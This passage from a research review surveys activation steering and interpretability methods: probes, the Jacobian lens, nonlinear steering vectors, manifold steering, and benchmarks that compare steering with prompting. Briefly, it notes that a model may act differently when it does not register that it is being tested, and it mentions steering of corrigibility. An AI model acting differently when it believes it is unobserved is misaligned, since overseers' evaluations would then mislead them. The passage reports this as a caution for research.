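In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training probes on varied subjects produced directions that worked across those subjects. The results were strongest for single attention heads.

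This is better evidence of a link between reading and control than the gambling experiment, perhaps because the truth of a statement affects far more text than whether a gambler has settled up. But Mendozza and Søgaard take the steering result as their evidence that the model uses these directions. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, steering shows that the directions can influence behaviour. We would expect this if the model used them, but the vector could also work through some other route.

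### One vector for four behaviours

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built vectors for which that gap is as wide as possible. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. People who use it usually also assume that moving further along a direction makes its concept stronger, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Much everyday steering depends on both assumptions, for instance when an operator increases α to make replies more polite or adds a brevity vector to make them short as well.

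In his first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄, so that adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different task and no other. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In his second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

A few units in an MLP are enough to make this possible in principle. Let r(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and let a be the position along some direction. The function

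r(a − 1) − 2r(a − 1.5) + r(a − 2)

is zero up to a = 1, rises to 0.5 at a = 1.5, falls back to zero at a = 2 and stays there. A later layer with such units responds to a direction only within a narrow band of strengths, and other units could respond to other bands. For a vector like Hewitt's, the question of which concept it represents has no answer until someone specifies the strength.

One objection is that these vectors may have nothing to do with how the model represents anything. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector to make the desired outputs more likely, with a penalty for distorting the model's probabilities. A search over thousands of dimensions might find vectors that meet these criteria but don't resemble anything the model normally uses. A difference of means or an SAE feature at least comes from activations that real text produced.

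Hewitt disagrees. He argues that an average of many activations is also a strange object in a high-dimensional space, and he sees no reason to treat it or an SAE feature as more natural. Vectors from gradient descent also steer better without lowering the quality of the text. He accepts that a precise definition of naturalness might exclude his examples, and he invites anyone who relies on the distinction to offer one and show that it does.

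One possible definition would require the edited activation to resemble those that ordinary text produces. In the two-entry model, raising a₂ alone fails this test because it gives the activation (z, z + 1), which no input could produce, whereas the edit (1, 1) passes. But many ordinary steering vectors would probably also fail at high strengths, so this definition would not cleanly separate Hewitt's vectors from everyone else's.

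His experiments prove that directions in common language models need not behave linearly. They do not show how often vectors from ordinary methods behave nonlinearly, since he trained his vectors to behave that way, and he says that some directions may be truly linear. Operators can check a particular vector by testing it at every strength and in every combination they plan to use, since a smooth response at low strengths does not guarantee one at higher strengths.

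### The Jacobian lens

Researchers use a probe to find a direction associated with a variable, and only then test whether the direction affects anything. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start with the effect instead. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, developed at Anthropic, defines what an activation contains by its average effect on what the model might write.

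A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which output i rises, per unit, when input j increases very slightly. Let h be the activation at some layer and position t, and h_final the activation after the last layer at the same position or a later one, t′. The J-lens uses the average

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

over positions, all later positions in the text, and a thousand prompts. It then treats this table as if it were the rest of the network:

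lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here W_U is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. High-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts.

In the two-entry model, the Jacobian of the output is (0, 3), so the lens computes 3a₂ and gives no weight to a₁, the copy that doesn't affect the output. The lens also needs no labelled examples, but it can only describe an activation in words from the model's vocabulary.

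The logit lens, an older method, applies W_U directly to activations in the middle of the network, as if J changed nothing. This works reasonably well in late layers and poorly in early ones. The tuned lens fits a regression from each layer to the model's final output. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned and published alongside the research, explains why a regression is less suitable than the Jacobian. If a model is thinking about basketball, a regression predicts everything it is likely to be thinking about by the last layer, including associations it has yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of thinking about basketball very slightly more, which excludes that further processing.

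### Swapping a thought for another

Each token has its own direction in the J-lens, so Gurnee and colleagues could exchange one concept for another. They measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two words, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Many of their experiments made the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, which makes it harder for the model to recover the original concept from other positions or layers.

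One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is not in the prompt, but it appeared in the lens at middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

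Because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output, those directions will necessarily have some ability to change it. But this doesn't guarantee that the direction for "ant" will lead to "6". The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", which would explain the result without any intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

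They also compared the lens with a conventional reading, the difference of means. For each intermediate concept, they took the mean activation over prompts that imply it and subtracted the mean over all the concepts. They then split this vector into a part made of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-lens directions fixed. Most of what a difference of means picks up about these concepts therefore has little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

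### Readable in the lens but not used

Because the J-lens averages over many contexts, a word can appear in it even when the model isn't using that word in the current context. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the name of the language with another, for example "Spanish" with "French". The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every case.

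A model can thus use a variable in an activation for one output but not for another. The model must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but that information did not pass through the swapped directions. An auditor who tested the swap only on continuations would have concluded that the model ignores the language of the text.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

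Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-lens directions as a workspace, a small set of representations that the model can report and use for reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside this set. These directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in activations, so principal component analysis could easily miss them.

The same approach works on smaller components. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use the J-lens to read what individual neurons, the hidden units of an MLP, add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron does not mention John. It is based on an association between the neuron's activity and the input, so it missed what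 the neuron contributes to the output.

### How far to trust the lens

A Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a swap, which is a large change. Hewitt's vectors show that a model can respond very differently as strength increases. The lens also averages over contexts in which the same direction may do different things. If a direction raises a word's logit by 3 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the rest, the lens gives 1.5, which is wrong in both cases.

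A direction's average effect also depends on the choice of text and on the averaging over later positions. Elie's *J-space, open models*, an informal series of experiments run mostly by an AI agent, separated the effects of small edits by how many tokens after the edit they occurred. At most a quarter of an edit's immediate effect reached the next token. A large average effect may therefore be a poor guide to how long an edit would influence a reply.

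The review reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using only 25 prompts to compute the averages. Its author finds the spider-and-ant type of experiment convincing, but expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to produce false positives. Errors matter more for edits than for readings, because ablating an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the error. In experiments on longer replies, suppressing the direction for "test" may only stop the model from writing the word, and a model that has not written that it is being tested may act differently for that reason alone. The review therefore recommends the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses about why a model did something, to be checked by other means.

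## Does knowing the shape of a representation improve steering?

Most of the edits described so far add a multiple of one vector, so raising the strength α moves the activation along a straight line. This suits a concept whose activations also lie along a line. If they lie along a curve, a straight line between two ordinary activations can pass through points unlike any that real text produces.

The days of the week are the standard example. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a language model's activations for the seven days lie roughly in a circle, in calendar order. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* traces the circle to the training text, where "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days.

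Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre. Its distance from the days ranges from 0.81 (Tuesday and Wednesday) to 1.22 (Saturday), so it is not close to any of them. On the line from Monday to Tuesday, the activation stays at least 0.90 from the centre. How much harm straight steering does therefore depends on how much the curve bends between the two ends. Goodfire accepts that straight steering works when the concept lies on a line.

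Researchers call a smooth curve or surface near which activations lie a manifold. Manifold steering moves an activation along it instead of cutting across.

### Changing a mean but not a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on a task with a known correct output. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, such as "533,460,689,432". The model has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly give the distribution it predicts. After about 100 numbers, the predicted distribution closely matches the one the numbers were drawn from.

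The researchers collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each set of activations formed a smooth, clearly bent curve, and the two curves were roughly at right angles.

They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500. For straight steering, they added a fraction of the difference between the average last-layer activations for means of 700 and 300. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the spread had grown far beyond 100. For manifold steering, they fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the means in between and moved along the curve. The predicted mean changed as intended, and the spread stayed much closer to 100.

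Nothing about normal distributions makes the widening inevitable. For a normal distribution, the logit of the number x should be

−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

Averaging this formula for means of 300 and 700 gives the same formula with a mean of 500 and an unchanged σ. Steering along a straight line just before the logits would therefore have worked if the model's logits had exactly this form. The logits probably depart from this form far from the mean, where the probabilities are tiny and errors add little to the loss.

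A wider prediction can also be correct. Someone who knows that the mean is either 300 or 700, with equal probability, should predict a mixture with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. The model's predictions also widen when the evidence changes. Sarfati and colleagues switched the source from a mean of 300 to one of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean followed quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. Without steering, then, the model does not follow the curve of constant spread from one prediction to the other. That curve is still the right one for an operator who wants to change only the mean.

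### Probes that turn along the curve

Sarfati and colleagues needed average activations for the values in between to fit the curve. They also tried to find a route using a linear field probe, which Julian Yocum and colleagues proposed in 2025. This is a family of linear probes, one for each value of a variable. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, which gave them a weight vector w_μ for each.

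The classifier was 87 per cent accurate at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. Vectors for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs of higher means. The mean is therefore easy to read throughout the range, but not along a single direction.

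Steering along the fixed direction w₇₀₀ − w₃₀₀ again pushed the standard deviation of the predictions far from 100. The researchers then changed the direction as the target mean rose, using a weighted combination of the nine vectors. This kept the standard deviation roughly constant for means between about 300 and 500, but not outside that range. One difficulty is that the probes identify directions that separate the values, but activations don't necessarily move in those directions as the value changes. The probes also don't determine how large the edit should be.

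An independent rerun with the same model reproduced the advantage of both curved routes. But its estimated probe vectors matched the trained ones less closely than the original study's did, even with the original code.

Knowing the two curves is not enough to control both the mean and the spread. Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the activations for all combinations of the two by adding a movement along one curve to a movement along the other. Raising the mean may therefore require a different edit when σ is 20 than when σ is 100.

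### One curve for activations and another for outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a broader case for curved steering in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32, on the last token before the answer. They reduced each activation to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer, which gave seven points, one per day. They then joined the points into a loop with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces.

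They did the same with the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To measure how far apart two such lists p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical lists of probabilities and 1 for lists that do not overlap. Apart from a constant factor, it is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, so a spline can run through the square roots just as it runs through activations. The outputs also formed a loop, because a model that answers "Monday" gives most of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday.

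The researchers then steered between every pair of days, stopping at 50 points, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability passed from each day to the next in calendar order along the activation curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, the probability of unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single day.

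To score a path, they measured how far the steered outputs strayed from the curve of natural ones, M. If p(t) is the output at point t of the path, the energy is

E = ∫ min over q in M of [ −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t) qᵢ) ] dt, for t from 0 to 1

The quantity in square brackets is the Bhattacharyya distance. It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows without limit as their overlap approaches zero. A low energy therefore means the steered model behaves much as the unsteered model does on some question of the same kind.

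Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, using a method they call pullback steering. They chose a path along the output curve and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce those outputs. The optimiser worked in 32 of the 64 components and had no information about where natural activations lie. They then calculated an R² for how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, and did the same for a straight line.

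| Task | Correlation with distances along the output curve: activation curve / straight line | Energy: curve / straight line | R² with the activation curve: optimised path / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

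On average, straight steering had 2.8 times the energy of manifold steering.

Two further tasks go beyond single curves in language models. In one, each square of a 5 × 5 grid had an arbitrary word as its label, and the model's prompt was a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The activations came to form a curved sheet, and steering along one of its two coordinates changed the row but barely changed the column. The other task used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, whereas steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

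### How much of the gain comes from geometry

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that geometry is "the proper object for enabling principled control". Their results support less than that.

The distance correlations are the weakest evidence. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order in which the curve visits the averages. Distance along any such curve grows with the number of steps, whatever the model has learned. Distances along two curves, each drawn through a different set of 91 random points in a high-dimensional space, would also correlate almost perfectly. The straight-line distances would correlate poorly, because random points in such a space are all about equally far apart. In the video task, the output probabilities are calculated from the activations' distances to the averages, so the correlation of 0.99 there is also unsurprising, and the decoded video frames are better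 evidence.

The energies come from real interventions, but the comparison favours the curve. Between Monday and Thursday, the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which should produce ordinary answers of "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" when inserted. The straight line uses only the averages for Monday and Thursday. A fairer comparison would be with a chain of straight segments from each day to the next, which uses the same labelled examples as the curve and differs from it only between neighbouring days. The numbers experiment has a similar problem, because anyone who can draw the curve already has an average activation for a mean of 500 and could steer directly to it.

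Both routes also end at the same activation, so an operator who wants the model to say "Thursday" can insert the average activation for Thursday and ignore the path. The path matters when the operator wants an intermediate result, such as a moderately formal reply, and has no examples of it to average.

Energy also doesn't measure whether steering worked. An edit with no effect would score very well, because it leaves the model's output natural. When operators steer because they dislike what a model usually does, as they often do, low energy could be a sign of failure. A better score would combine progress towards the operator's target with damage to everything else, as in the experiment on means and spreads.

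The reverse test is Wurgaft and colleagues' best reply. The optimiser received only the desired outputs, yet it found paths that bent towards the activation curve, even though very different activations could in principle have given the same outputs. The grid task also supports them, because the model could not have learned that arrangement of words in training. However, the R² ignores any movement outside the directions in which the activation curve extends, and it reached only 0.47 for the concept of age.

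They acknowledge other limits. Their tasks have a known set of answers in a known order, and those answers are the concept they steer. They looked only at the next token and have not tested refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which they say may need several geometric structures at once or a different kind of object.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the fair comparison for the spline is a chain of segments connecting the representations of neighbouring days, the case for a continuous curve depends on what lies between those representations. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found very little there.

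Gupta and colleagues built the weekday loop in the same way but steered at layer 2, at the token that names the day, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As with Hewitt's vectors, equal steps around the loop had unequal effects. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation at layer 28 was 3.7 times as sensitive to small movements around the loop when they started between days as when they started at a day. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. When they counted movements in all directions equally, the ratio fell to 1.12, and in GPT-2 XL the contrast nearly vanished.

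Steering at layer 28 gave smooth changes, as in the original experiment, but little computation remains after that layer. On the original arithmetic questions, steering the named day worked about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22. Steering the last token did not work until layer 18. The smooth transitions at layer 28 therefore come from editing an answer that the model has largely worked out already. Wurgaft and colleagues reasonably chose a late layer so that the concept would be fully formed, but we can learn little from their result about how the model reasons with days.

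Gupta and colleagues also tried to find text that would put an activation between two days. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that words like "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. These words did cause shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit off the loop, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, changed it by one to two hours.

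Uncertainty was another candidate. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days, rather than settling between them, and moved towards the centre of the wheel as the sentence became less certain. The model's own activations therefore sometimes lie inside the loop, which a straight path crosses. If a model stored its beliefs about the day linearly, as the small networks do for their sources, an even chance of Monday or Thursday would lie halfway along the straight line between them. Gupta and colleagues did not find that pattern. Still, "halfway between Monday and Thursday" can mean either a day in between or doubt about which of the two is right, and these meanings call for different paths.

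Finally, they examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifts the activations for all seven days together. When they removed this shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. Adding the difference between two days to an activation preserves the shift, but setting the edited components to a fixed point on the loop overwrites it in those components.

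These findings suggest that steering around the weekday loop depends almost entirely on the averages for the seven days, and that the curve drawn through them adds little. This may be specific to days, which are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as the mean of a list of numbers, to future work. They also caution that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the regions that natural activations occupy.

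### Steering without labels or a known order

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to remove the need for labelled prompts and a known order. They trained a small network to give each activation new coordinates, in which the distance between two activations matches the Hellinger distance between the outputs they lead to. The steering path is the shortest route in those coordinates, so it avoids needless changes in output. The method still needs a list of the possible answers.

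They tested it on the same four tasks using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The last two columns show the average probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Target probability, straight or spline | Target probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
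| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The spline's large advantage over the straight line is absent here, and the spline did slightly worse on two tasks. Neither method had much effect in this setup, so this is not a clear failure to replicate. On weekdays, a day was the most likely next token at only 4 or 5 per cent of the points along either path, and the target was the top answer at the end for only 29 per cent of pairs. The result does show that the spline's advantage depends on details other than the shape of the curve.

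The learned path did better on weekdays and months, but the comparison is uneven because it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the other two methods changed only a 64-dimensional part of it. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the learned path's strength. The ages task is the most informative because the learned path had by far the highest target probability but also the worst energy. An operator who wanted the model to give a particular age would therefore choose the method with the worst energy score.

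### From weekdays to personas

Personas have no calendar order, and they affect whole conversations. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. Each persona was a description in the prompt, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. The model answered 40 questions in character, and they averaged its activations and subtracted those of the model without a persona.

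They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours in a network, counting steps in rarely used directions as longer. To move from one persona to another, they took the shortest route through the network, smoothed it, and steered towards points along it. A route through many real personas should avoid empty regions that a straight line might cross.

For pairs where this route differed most from a straight line, the replies at intermediate points were more consistent with each other than with straight steering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average similarity between replies was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for straight steering. For pairs where the route was nearly straight, all methods did about equally well. Three human judges rated the naturalness of 100 dialogues, giving the curved routes an average of 3.82 out of 5 and the straight ones 3.41.

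The gain appears only where the route bends, as the geometric account predicts. This is the best evidence so far that curvature matters outside tasks with a fixed list of answers. But a model can also score well on similarity between replies by repeating itself, and a high score does not show that the replies fit the intended mixture of two personas. The curved route also uses 2,000 examples, compared with two for the straight one. In Mistral-7B, an unsmoothed chain of neighbouring personas scored as well for consistency as the full method, so much of the benefit may come from passing close to real examples.

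Other work uses geometry to adapt the edit to the prompt. In a study of corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, *Curveball Steering* (2026) sorted the activations into clusters and calculated a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed considerably from the single vector for the whole dataset, which suggests that the best direction depends on where the activation starts.

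*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) corrects steering vectors without a map of where activations lie. The researchers measured how sharply the model's behaviour responds to a small change in the steering vector along each direction. A few directions were far more sensitive than the rest, and the researchers attribute most of the misbehaviour of ordinary steering vectors to them. Removing these directions left most of the vector intact and gave better results in open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested, across three tasks and three model families. An operator can apply this correction to an existing steering vector for a behaviour such as refusal, for which nobody yet has a curve to follow.

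## How dependable is steering as a means of control?

A company that has found a politeness vector for its customer-service bot needs to know four things before relying on it:

- Effect: whether the vector produces the change the company wants, as precisely as it needs.
- New prompts: whether the vector still works on messages unlike those used to build and test it.
- Strength: how far the behaviour will move at a given α.
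- Side effects: whether the bot stays as accurate, fluent and safe as before.

Researchers have tested all four, mostly on open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A steering vector can do well on one and badly on another.

### From broad traits to exact words

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how specific a behaviour steering can produce. They used 72 concepts at three levels of detail. For the trait of autonomy, the model has to express autonomy at the broadest level, do so through self-directed choice at the middle level, and use the word "self-authored" at the most specific level.

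They compared prompting with several kinds of steering vector on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. One kind was a difference of means, and another, RePS, was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these three scores, averaged over the three models. The harmonic mean is close to zero if any of the scores is.

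| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control weakens as the demand becomes more specific, but in these averages nearly all the loss comes at the last step, when the reply must include an exact word. This is probably because adding the same vector at every token does not specify where in the reply the word should go. The failure matters less because an operator who needs an exact word can ask for it in the prompt. For broad traits, steering did about as well as prompting.

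### The same vector on different prompts

These are averages, so the vector may have the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and calculated the slope for each question separately. For several behaviours, the vector moved the model the wrong way on almost half the questions.

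Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A and others when it was option B, although the researchers had balanced the options when they built the vectors. Most vectors still worked when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, though usually less well. Vectors carried over best to prompts where the unsteered model behaved much as it did on the original prompts. This is a drawback for operators, who usually steer to get behaviour that the model does not already show.

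Later work found similar problems. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Very strong steering worked on nearly all of these but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied 36 vectors, built from prompts that elicit a style, to summaries and emails, where the traits became much weaker. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent.

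A vector can also keep its intended effect on new prompts while its side effects grow. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 out of 2 in both English and the other languages. But the concept score does not capture the side effects, which were larger in the other languages. Relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58.

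### Switching languages at different layers

Steering controls the language of a reply well, and language is easier to check than politeness. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran principal component analysis on activations from sentences in two languages and used the component that best separated them at each layer as the steering direction. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction at layer 18 produced replies to English prompts in which 99.4 per cent of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random direction of the same size. Steering between English and Chinese worked in seven models from four families.

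However, the right settings varied by model and language pair. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 of 24, while steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. The effective layers were different in other models. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5 per cent of attempts to steer from Chinese to English succeeded without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6 per cent from English to Chinese. These attempts covered every layer and many strengths, so the percentages indicate how much room for error an operator has rather than the best possible result. In every model tested at full depth, strong edits in the last quarter of the network typically caused repetition or other breakdowns.

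Srivastav also ablated the direction by setting each activation's position along it to the average. On prompts that normally produce Chinese, ablation in the early and middle layers changed little. Ablation at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 per cent, and the model mostly wrote English instead. So the direction influences the choice of language, but removing it does not erase the model's information about language. Srivastav considers it one part of a more distributed representation. An operator can therefore control a variable well without having found everywhere the model stores it.

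### What steering costs

Even a successful edit can damage a model's other abilities. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description such as "be funny", selects SAE features to match and sets their strengths. The study used it to steer Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters towards each of 14 styles while they answered 171 academic questions. A language model then scored the style and coherence of the reasoning out of 5.

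| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Steering reduced accuracy most for the styles least suited to an exam. Steering the smaller model towards an educational and accessible style cut its accuracy to 24.7 per cent, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. Styles such as "professional" already scored near the top of the scale without steering, so the averages understate both the change in style and the loss of accuracy for styles that the model shows little of unless steered.

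Some of the lost accuracy may come from broken formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply without a properly marked answer as wrong. Srivastav separated wrong answers from invalid ones in a test of 200 school science questions. Qwen 3.5-2B got 92 per cent right without steering and 80.5 per cent when a moderate edit made it reason in Chinese. Of the steered replies that contained a valid answer, however, 92.5 per cent were right, so the edit seems to have disrupted the format more than the reasoning. A strong edit produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, so it would have scored higher than the moderate edit on a measure of language alone.

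### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, since it needs no access to activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard comparison. It takes 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and tests how well each method gets two Gemma-2 models to work a concept into replies to ordinary instructions. The steering score is again a harmonic mean of scores for concept, relevance and fluency, this time from 0 to 2. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

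| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was clearly the best method for steering. In the table, how well a method detects a concept also has little to do with how well it steers. The linear probe is among the best at detection and the worst at steering, and choosing SAE features that detect a concept well did not improve steering at all.

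AxBench may be an unusually hard test of steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of its labels concern particular tokens rather than broader ideas, and Xu and colleagues found steering weakest when the target is exact wording. Results also depend on which features are used. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE features with supervision and scored nearly as high on AxBench as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though LoRA itself scored only 0.615.

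A more promising approach imitates how prompts change activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the effect of popular steering methods doesn't vary this way. They trained a method, PSR, to imitate this pattern by setting the steering strength separately for each token, and it compared well with prompting on AxBench. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only a few tokens, sometimes just one, often keeps much of the control and does less damage to general abilities.

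The newest broad comparison, published by Yang and colleagues in October 2026, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, into a single score. One version of PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, as it had on AxBench, but had larger side effects. No activation method beat prompting at expressing the concept without larger side effects. The comparison did not include manifold steering, and its ranking depends on weighting all eleven measures equally.

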